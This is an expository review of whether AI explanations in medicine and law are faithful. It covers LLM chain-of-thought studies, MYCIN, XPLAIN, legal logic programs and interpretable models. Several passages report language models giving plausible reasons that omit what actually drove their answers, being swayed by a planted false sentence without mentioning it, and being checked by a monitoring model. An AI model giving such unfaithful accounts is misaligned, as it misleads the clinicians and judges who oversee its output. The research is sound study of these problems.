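Hint tests use an artificial influence. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, instead tested the reasons six models gave for their answers to 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered a question and listed five clinical concepts as its reasons. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as necessary.

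One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show a low level of parathyroid hormone. Removing the small jaw and cleft palate from the question did not change the answer, but removing the heart defect did.

Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary in this sense. The average share of necessary concepts was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models may reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a similar result for commercial models on medical questions. Removing a single reasoning step improved accuracy more often than it reduced it, though the removal procedure itself may have affected the results.

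The share can also be low when explanations are faithful. The rule for apixaban lowers the dose if a patient meets at least two of three conditions. Suppose a simple program applies this rule, treats a missing value as a condition not met, and explains its answer by listing every condition the patient meets. Its explanations are faithful by design.

| Patient | Conditions met | Conditions left after removing one | Does the dose change? | Share "necessary" |
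|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 years old, 58 kg, creatinine 1.1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 82 years old, 58 kg, creatinine 1.8 | 3 | 2 | No | 0 of 3 |

The program used the same rule and gave a true explanation both times, but the share is zero for the patient with the more clear-cut case. The same happens whenever there is more evidence than the answer needs. If two findings each prove a diagnosis, removing either one doesn't change the answer, even if the model used both.

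Easy questions tend to have plenty of evidence, and models usually answer them correctly. Correct answers could therefore have a lower share than wrong ones even if every explanation were faithful. The results fit this pattern. MiniMax-M2.5's share was 0.035 on questions that most models got right and 0.382 on the hardest questions, of which there were only 23. But shortcuts on easy questions would produce the same pattern, so the test can't distinguish between these causes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned an earlier measure on similar grounds. That measure treats reasoning as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it, which also happens when the question is easy for the model.

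Removing several concepts at once would help distinguish the two explanations. For the patient with three conditions, removing any two changes the dose. If a model's answer stays the same after researchers remove everything it cited, its list probably left out what decided the answer. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can distort their measure and suggest such tests for future work. Shapley values have other faults, but they avoid this distortion because they consider every combination of inputs, and they would give each of the three conditions a third of the credit.

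Another problem is that models sometimes change their answer by chance, even when nothing has been removed. Over ten runs of the same question, the small medical model OpenBioLLM gave the same answer only 73% of the time on average. If its answers varied as much in the removal test, about 27% would have changed anyway, almost the same as the 28% that Bolla and colleagues measured. Models are probably less consistent on questions they get wrong, which would raise the share of wrong answers that change.

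Bolla and colleagues also found that, on average, two models gave the same answer to 81% of questions but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. (This overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of different concepts in the two lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1 in 9, or 11%.) The low overlap suggests that models agree for different reasons, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems. However, the measure probably often counted two wordings of the same concept as different concepts, because a single model's lists from repeated runs of the same question overlapped by only about 3% to 14%, even though its reasoning stayed fairly similar in meaning.

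### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. A short text can't include every influence, so an omission may mean only that the text is incomplete. When they ran the hint test on three small models, it classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. But in many of their experiments, replacing this reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had affected those answers.

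The models also answered the same question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor's hint was close to 90%. For the other two it stayed below 50%, and when the hint was hidden in the formatting or in labels attached to the question, extra attempts made little difference.

Their third test measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Let x be the question without the hint and x′ the question with it. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and c′ the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If p(x, c) is the probability that the model then chooses the hinted answer, the two effects are

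direct effect = average of p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Zaman and Srivastava measured the indirect effect by combining the original question with the reasoning that the hint produced, so any increase must come through the reasoning. With the professor's hint, they found a significant indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, which means the reasoning had helped to produce the answer.

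This is good evidence that omitting a hint doesn't make reasoning false, but it shouldn't reassure a reviewer much. A doctor normally reads one text, not 16. A hint can also influence the answer by making the reasoning one-sided. For example, the model might discuss only the symptoms that fit the professor's answer. Each sentence might then be true and might have contributed to the answer, but the doctor wouldn't learn why the model chose those symptoms.

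### A false statement in a medical question

Misleading hints also occur in real medical records. A doctor may enter a wrong diagnosis, and colleagues may copy it from note to note until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, simulated this by adding one false sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer or asserted that the wrong answer was correct.

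The study tested R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, whose full reasoning is public, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which shows only its response. For a subset of 1,153 questions, it also checked whether these texts mentioned the false sentence.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | Response didn't mention the false evidence | Response didn't mention the bare assertion |
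|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often than the invented evidence did, and fewer responses mentioned it. The two open models' reasoning was much more informative, omitting the false sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. Of the responses that didn't mention the assertion, 61% to 88% had followed it, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 was 71 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more likely when it was attributed to the patient.

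Linzmayer and Elhadad then had another AI model look for answers that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced. They set it to wrongly flag 5% of normal answers. When it was given gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and a description of typical warning signs, it caught 78% of the influenced answers. When it was given only the responses, it caught at most 32%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers based the description on the same data they used for the test. Without the description, the best results were 46% with the reasoning and 18% with only the responses.

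Even a monitor that catches 78% of cases would raise many false alarms in a hospital if misleading statements were rare. Suppose they misled the model in 100 of 10,000 answers. The monitor would catch 78 of those and also flag 495 normal answers, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. If the monitor read only the responses, about one in 16 would be real.

### Does it matter what produced the answer?

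Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to a single decision if the reviewer can verify the answer. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who argued that people often solve a problem by quick intuition and then work out a justification more slowly. The justification misdescribes how they found the answer, but it can still show that the answer is right. In the apixaban example, a language model might have copied the dose from an old letter and then written an explanation based on the FDA label. The doctor could still check the patient's age, weight and creatinine against the label's dosing rule.

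Most clinical and judicial answers don't allow such a complete check, as Fok and Weld themselves believe. Suppose yesterday's note wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, and a model repeats the diagnosis because of the note. The answer the doctor sees mentions only the patient's fever and the opacity on the X-ray. Both findings are real but don't settle the question, so the doctor also considers that a usually accurate model agrees with the colleague who wrote the note. If the answer had mentioned the note, the doctor would have known that the model's diagnosis wasn't an independent second opinion. The model's accuracy in tests is also a poor guide if the tests didn't include misleading notes.

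Faithfulness therefore matters more the more the doctor has to trust the system. The doctor doesn't need to trust it at all if the stated facts and rule prove the answer. Otherwise, accepting the answer requires some trust, which may be misplaced if something undisclosed influenced the answer.

In court, people also need to be able to contest the reasons for a decision. Suppose a program drafts a ruling in a landlord's favour because the judge's old emails sided with landlords, but the draft cites only the lease. The tenant can dispute what the lease means but not the influence of the emails. Human judges have unstated motives too, and an appeal court mainly asks whether the stated reasons support the ruling. That test is adequate when the law allows only one result. But when a judge has discretion, such as over a prison sentence, the same stated reasons might support any term from two to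 four years, and an unstated reason could determine the length.

Faithful reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in which the models had to request test results. The best model had an overall accuracy of 68%. For the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, 91% of the texts met a proposed standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. Models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, but a good score did not guarantee a right answer. In the last stage, the models obtained only about 26% of the available information and often did not request genetic results that were important for choosing a treatment. A doctor would be more likely to catch these errors from a list of the test results the model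 hadn't seen than from a more accurate account of how it interpreted the others.

### The case against asking for reasons

Lack and colleagues argue that people should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons for their answers. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a model seem to think like a person, and many people already believe that computers are more objective and capable than humans. Together, these impressions can lead a doctor to treat the model as an expert and give its view more weight than the patient's own evidence. In one study that Lack and colleagues cite, some participants who saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts reported that "the model must know something I don't".

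They add that even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe how a model reached a wrong answer without leading anyone to reject that answer. Like Alex John London, they would rather rely on clinical studies of whether a system helps patients. They accept that written reasoning can make answers more accurate and easier to moderate, so models could still produce it internally.

Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment of their own. Much of the evidence they cite concerns other kinds of explanation, such as feature scores. In one cited study that did include explanations by language models, experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than laypeople did. This suggests the danger may be smaller for the people who would review the recommendations, but only experiments with radiologists and other doctors can show how written reasoning affects them.

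Lack and colleagues also don't separate a model's account of its own thinking from claims about the patient. A doctor can compare "Creatinine was 1.1 mg/dL yesterday" with the chart, and can look up a cited source, but can't check "I initially suspected pneumonia but reconsidered." A ban on reasons would remove both kinds of statement, and could make the software harder to exempt from US device regulation, since FDA expects exempt software to show clinicians the basis for its recommendations.

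## How do rule-based systems justify a recommendation, and where does the justification stop?

A language model can write a convincing argument for an answer but leave out the factors that determined it. A rule-based system can avoid this by printing the rules it used. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It eventually had about 500 if-then rules, which the researchers worked out with specialists in infectious disease.

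### Asking MYCIN why and how

MYCIN used *backward chaining*, working from a goal back to the facts it needed. To identify a bacterium, for example, it searched for rules with conclusions about the bacterium's identity. Any condition in those rules that it couldn't yet confirm became a new goal. It prompted the doctor for facts that no rule could supply.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a consultation about bacteria from a patient's blood. MYCIN has established that the bacteria are rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, which is that bacteria with those three properties probably belong to the family Enterobacteriaceae if the patient caught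 them outside hospital. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the rule that uses the family to identify the species.

The HOW command traces a conclusion back to its source. If the doctor asks how MYCIN concluded that the bacteria can grow with or without oxygen, it gives the number of the rule it used. If the doctor asks where the result of the staining test came from, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

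MYCIN could also explain why it had not used a rule, because it recorded every rule it tried and the condition that made a rule fail. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) gives an example in which a doctor asks whether MYCIN considered steroids. MYCIN names the rule that mentions them and states that it had already recorded that the patient was not taking any.

These explanations are faithful to the system's reasoning because the same rule produces both the conclusion and the text. MYCIN's researchers built its rules from about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so changing a rule also changed its explanation. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) contrasts this with "canned text", sentences that programmers write separately and may forget to update when they change the program. MYCIN's explanation routines could not, however, read the code that chose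 which rules to try. The programmers had built their knowledge of that code into the routines, so a later change to the code could have made some explanations false.

### What a certainty factor means

Most of MYCIN's rules gave evidence for a conclusion without proving it. Each such rule had a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined them as

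a + b(1 − a)

Two of the rules Clancey prints apply to bacterial meningitis when the only evidence about its cause is circumstantial. One supports *E. coli* as the cause with a strength of 0.4 if the patient takes corticosteroids, and the other supports it with a strength of 0.2 if the patient is an alcoholic over 17. For a patient who meets both conditions, the combined strength is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52.

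A doctor could easily check this sum, but couldn't tell from the number alone whether it meant an infection was likely or only dangerous. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the MYCIN team, acknowledges that most certainty factors mixed probability with the harm a mistake could do. For patients with burns, for instance, the team gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics.

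The way experts divided their knowledge into rules could also affect the result, because MYCIN generally ignored conclusions with a strength of 0.2 or less. Two rules of strength 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is too weak to count, but a third raises the total to 0.27. Clancey objected to such small factors in a 1976 email to colleagues, because nobody had a reliable sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1.

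The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors had little effect on the treatments it recommended, partly because a single antibiotic often works against several bacteria. When the team rounded every factor to the nearest 0.2 and reran ten meningitis cases, the treatment did not change in any of them. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, it changed in three. However, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that the factors' original definition was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe favoured belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

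### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten treatment plans: one from MYCIN, five from infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, three from less experienced colleagues (including a medical student), and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the plans without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer.

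The raters found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN covered every treatable organism that turned out to be responsible for an infection, while five of the human prescribers missed at least one.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the raters often disagreed. In one case, four of them would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's plan unacceptable. The raters judged only the advice and didn't use WHY or HOW, so the study didn't test whether MYCIN's explanations would have helped a doctor recognize a bad plan. Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care.

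### The reason behind the rule

Clancey found out what MYCIN's explanations lacked when he tried to teach medical students with its rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. MYCIN applied it correctly and could print it, but had no record of the reason, which is that the drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth.

A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can tell when to break it. Without the reason, the doctor can't tell whether breaking the rule risks the child's appearance or the child's life. If an infection might kill the child and no other drug is suitable, stained teeth are the lesser harm. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, recommends doxycycline, a tetracycline, for children of any age with suspected Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that can kill within days.

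Knowing the reason for a rule also helps when circumstances change. Clancey describes an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the fungus by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried it to the Bay Area. A program that checked only for travel to the valley would have missed these patients, but a doctor who knew that travel mattered because it exposed people to the fungus could have worked out what had happened.

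Some rules need almost no stored justification, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant. A causal explanation, however, could go on almost forever. Explaining why tetracycline blackens teeth soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests stopping at something the reader already accepts, for example that nobody wants black teeth.

The reasons for a rule can be hard to obtain too. Doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave only long, tentative answers. A familiar reason may also be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because the bacteria eat the glucose. Researchers later discredited this explanation, although the rule was still useful.

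Clancey once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he wrote that a more accurate label would have described the rules as the team's representations of what three of the doctors knew.

### Building a program from medical reasons

One solution is to store the medical reasons first and derive the rules from them. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adapted its explanations to the user. Swartout's XPLAIN automatically wrote large parts of an advice program from stored medical knowledge.

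The program gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic dose. An older version produced explanations by translating its code into English. When a patient had too much calcium in the blood, the explanation was that the program had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". This was true, but a doctor couldn't learn from it why calcium mattered.

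XPLAIN began with two kinds of knowledge:

- **Facts about the body.** Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. High calcium and digitalis have the same effect, which can cause a deadly heart rhythm.
- **Principles of treatment.** If something about a patient makes a drug more dangerous, look for it before prescribing, and give less of the drug if it is present.

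XPLAIN searched the facts for everything that matched the principle. It found low potassium and high calcium, wrote a step to check for each, and recorded how it had derived each step. If a doctor asked why the finished program needed the patient's potassium level, the program could use this record to explain the danger to the heart and the need for a lower dose. The explanation was faithful because XPLAIN had used those same facts to write the step.

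The justification still ended at the facts people had entered. When a calculation needed a number, XPLAIN prompted the developer for it, so a doctor could learn why to lower the dose but not necessarily why to lower it by a particular amount.

XPLAIN also didn't deal with confusion about the program's questions. In 1979 Swartout had asked medical students and more senior trainees to try the older program and say aloud whatever they wanted to ask. One didn't know how to answer a question about whether the patient's kidney function was stable, because the kidneys were working badly but no worse than before. The wrong answer to such a question could lead to the wrong dose even if every rule were correct.

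### An Act of Parliament as a program

Legislation might seem ideal for a rule-based system because someone has already written down the rules. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a British citizen or settled in the country. Simplified, the rule becomes:

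> X becomes a British citizen on date Y if X was born in the UK on date Y, Y is on or after 1 January 1983, and a parent of X was a British citizen or settled in the UK on date Y.

Suppose an official asks whether a child called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program reasons backwards from this question, as MYCIN did, and asks for the facts it needs. Written forwards, the derivation is:

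1. Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983, after the Act came into force.
2. William is Peter's father, and a father is a parent.
3. Just before the Act came into force, William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in the UK. He therefore became a British citizen on 1 January 1983.
4. Peter had a British parent at birth, so he became a citizen on 3 May 1983.
5. Peter is alive and has not lost his citizenship, so he was a citizen on 16 January 1984.

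The official can ask how the program reached any of these conclusions and compare the rule it used with the Act. This allows a much better check than the answer "yes" alone, but the rules are a translation of the Act and may contain errors.

A newborn baby found abandoned in the UK counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. This works well for exceptions, because a general rule then applies unless the program can show that an exception does. But if an abandoned baby's parents are unknown, the program can't prove that either qualifies. It may conclude that neither does, treat this as showing the contrary, and wrongly fail to recognize the baby as a citizen.

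Sergot and colleagues realized that the Act meant the opposite and changed the translation. In the faulty version, every step would have followed from the printed rules. To find the mistake, an official would have had to compare those rules with the Act and understand how Prolog handles missing information.

### When someone must decide what a word means

The Act also does not define some of its terms, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". Sergot and colleagues had the program assume that such conditions were met and give a qualified answer, for instance that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This answer shows which condition is still undecided, but an official must judge Peter's character.

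The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language *open texture*. In his best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people may disagree about a bicycle or a toy car. Lawmakers can add more rules to settle these cases, but those rules will contain words that need interpretation too.

Suppose a law allows a late application if the applicant had a reasonable excuse, and the applicant was caring for a sick parent. A program can prompt the official to enter whether the excuse was reasonable and derive everything else correctly. If a judge later asks why the program treated the excuse as reasonable, the only faithful explanation is that the official said it was, just as MYCIN's explanation for the staining test was that the user had said so. The trace identifies the question the judge needs to examine but gives no reasons for the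 official's answer.

### Arguing from earlier cases

Lawyers often argue about such words by comparing a dispute with earlier cases. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, modelled such arguments for trade secret disputes. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes a three-step process in which one side cited a case, the other contested it, and the first replied.

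In the invented example below, a firm accuses a rival of stealing a recipe. Each *factor* is a type of fact that favours one side.

| Factor | Side it favours | Present dispute | Case A (firm won) | Case B (rival won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm kept the recipe under guard | Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The firm revealed it to the rival in negotiations | Rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rival signed a confidentiality agreement | Firm | No | Yes | No |
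| Anyone could work out the recipe from the product | Rival | No | No | Yes |

The firm cites case A, which shares the first two factors. The rival replies that case A differs because the rival in that case had signed an agreement, and cites case B instead. The firm answers that in case B, unlike here, anyone could have worked out the recipe.

CATO, a later program for teaching law students to argue from cases, could also generate arguments about how much a difference mattered. Suppose the rival had called the recipe confidential in an email. CATO could generate the argument that the missing agreement is unimportant because the email also shows that the rival knew the recipe was secret. The other side could reply that the email, unlike an agreement, contains no promise.

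A judge could check this kind of explanation by reading the cited cases, and would see the best arguments for both sides. But before the program could compare the cases, people had to decide which factors were present in each one, and deciding whether a locked drawer counts as keeping a recipe under guard is another question of open texture. The comparison also doesn't settle which argument should win.

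### Conclusions that stand until an exception defeats them

In an *argumentation system*, a conclusion stands until a counterargument, such as an exception, defeats it. The conclusion can stand again if another argument defeats the counterargument. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a simple mathematical version, in which arguments are points and an arrow from one to another is an attack. A set of arguments is *admissible* if its members don't attack each other and the set attacks every argument that attacks a member. An admissible set is *preferred* if no larger admissible set contains it.

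Prajescu and Confalonieri give the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian at a crossing.

| Pedestrian's arguments | Driver's arguments |
|---|---|
| P1: The driver is at fault (attacks D1) | D1: The pedestrian is at fault (attacks P1) |
| P2: The pedestrian is a child who doesn't understand traffic rules (attacks D2) | D2: The pedestrian crossed on red (attacks P1) |
| P3: The driver had time to stop (attacks D3) | D3: The pedestrian ran out unpredictably (attacks P1) |
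| P4: The driver was distracted (attacks D4) | D4: The driver reacted as well as possible (attacks P3 and P4) |
| P5: The driver was speeding (attacks D1) | |

Nothing attacks P2 or P5, so D2 and D1 fail. The result then depends on P4 and D4, which attack each other. If the driver was distracted, all five of the pedestrian's arguments stand. If the driver reacted as well as possible, D3 defeats P1, and neither side establishes that the other is at fault. Both outcomes are preferred sets by Dung's definition. The graph therefore doesn't settle the case, but it shows the judge that the most important factual question is whether the driver was distracted or reacted as well as possible.

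Prajescu and Confalonieri instead declare the pedestrian the winner because the pedestrian's set has five arguments and the driver's has four. But a preferred set is an admissible set that cannot be enlarged and remain admissible, and it need not have the most arguments. The driver's four arguments are not admissible together, because none of them counters P2 or P5. In a second example, about copyright, the publisher wins although nothing in the graph counters the blogger's argument that he named the book and its author.

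### Do such explanations suit courts best?

Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that argumentation is the most robust form of explanation for courts. Their best reason is that it resembles a trial, in which each side can answer the other and new evidence can overturn a conclusion. It can also represent who has to prove what. The mistakes in their examples partly support their view, since anyone can find them by going through the listed attacks. But the mistakes also show that a graph can look convincing when its conclusion doesn't follow.

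Prajescu and Confalonieri's comparison with other methods is less persuasive. They write that people can't challenge rule-based explanations, but an official could dispute the rule about abandoned babies or any of the facts about William. In some argumentation systems, the outcome also depends on a ranking of values. In their example of a customer who wants a refund from a bank, they assume that the court puts customer protection first, which largely decides the case in the customer's favour. A judge with different priorities could reach the opposite result from the same arguments.

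An argument graph is faithful only if the system derives its answer from the graph. If a neural network predicts the ruling and a second program builds a graph to support that ruling, the graph is a post-hoc explanation and may not reflect how the network reached its prediction.

Prajescu and Confalonieri support their conclusion with invented disputes and a comparison of methods. They report no experiment with judges and list validation in real courts as future work. The resemblance to a trial is a good reason to run such an experiment, but it doesn't show that judges would catch more wrong recommendations.

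### Rules in hospitals and public offices

Hospitals now use rules widely, but usually for narrower tasks than MYCIN's. Prescribing software, for example, checks orders for allergies, interactions and wrong doses.

Large sets of rules can be hard to maintain. Clancey needed many hours with MYCIN's original developers to work out why they had arranged the rules as they had. Sergot and colleagues found that once they had hundreds of rules, luck largely determined whether a change was easy or required major restructuring.

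Doctors often dismiss alerts from prescribing software, and they may be right to. An alert may state its rule accurately and still be irrelevant, for instance if it warns against combining two drugs that the patient has safely taken together for years.

Rules can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose an alert reminds doctors to order regular blood tests for patients on a certain drug. The hospital's software then switches to a new internal code for the drug, but the rule still looks for the old one. Patients who start the drug after the change won't trigger the alert. A doctor couldn't find this fault by reading explanations, because the system gives no explanation when an alert doesn't appear.

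A rule can also work exactly as intended and be unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. These benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, the scheme would assume an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those with no income. It could then demand repayment of benefits that the person had been entitled to. Anyone could check the simple arithmetic, but that would not have revealed the error. Officials and recipients also needed to know that the calculation assumed equal earnings in every fortnight, which people could have checked against their payslips.

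## Can a learned model be made as open to checking as a set of rules?

When nobody can write down the rules that a rule-based system needs, developers usually train a model on past cases instead. If the trained model is small or simple enough for a person to read, it is called an *interpretable model*. The strictest version of this requirement is *simulatability*, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines as a person's ability to inspect the whole model at once and calculate its output.

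### The case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that hospitals and courts should use interpretable models instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones ("black boxes").

Rudin starts from the claim that a post-hoc explanation, meaning a second, simpler model that imitates the original, must be wrong somewhere. If it were completely faithful, it would be the same as the original, and nobody would need the original. If it matches the original in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a judge can't tell which. Even a good imitation may work differently from the original. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Race correlates with both in the data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race and give the judge a false reason for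 them.

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a judge can work through the same calculation that produced the output. The judge can also see what the calculation leaves out. COMPAS, the commercial risk tool in the *Loomis* case, doesn't consider how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who does know can weigh the seriousness of the offence separately.

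A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each defendant. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

The last premise is that readable models are often nearly as accurate as unreadable ones when the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

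Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would make companies that sell a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### Three rules that matched COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

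1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimizes

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

The penalty λ keeps the list short. If λ is 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can skip whole groups of them by proving that they can't contain the best one.

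In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), the readable rule lists that CORELS learned correctly predicted whether new defendants would be arrested 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a secret model. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets. Both methods wrongly predicted arrests much more often for black defendants than for white ones, so a readable model can have the same unequal error rates as a secret one.

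But readers can at least see the rule they object to. The first rule predicts that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested, based only on his age and sex. A defence lawyer could challenge that rule in court without technical help.

Programs can also learn point scores. Rudin gives an example that scores the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests and another if the number of prior arrests passes a higher threshold. An arrest under a local ordinance adds a point, as does being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older subtracts one.

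| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1 − total)). A 23-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has 2 points and an estimated risk of 73.1%. If one of the arrests turns out to belong to someone with the same name, the estimate falls to 50.0%.

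As with the Public Safety Assessment, a judge can check the inputs and the sum but not whether this person will be arrested.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

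One of the other methods learned readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors, when asked about this rule, thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send these patients home, they would have lost the care that had kept them alive.

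The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers knew how to correct the network for asthma, but they were afraid it had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression to use on patients, although it was less accurate than the network.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

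risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age and cancer) + …

Each contribution is a curve or small chart that a doctor can look at. The model had 56 of them and an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than two black-box methods (0.846 and 0.849). It had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but the team could delete or redraw that contribution. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the estimated risk too, and suspected the same cause as for asthma.

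A test on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma error. The patients with asthma would also have received intensive care, so the predictions would have come true. Finding the error required someone with some medical knowledge to read the model. A doctor reviewing a single patient could also catch it if the screen showed that asthma had reduced the risk score, but would have to notice one term among 56.

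### Reading a model and missing its mistakes

Fifty-six charts are too many to hold in mind, and rule lists can be even harder to follow. Rudin warns that older learning programs might produce 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. Finding those five is a hard computing problem and often requires an expert in the field as well as a programmer. Short models are even harder to build for images and free text, because a single pixel or word means little alone. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

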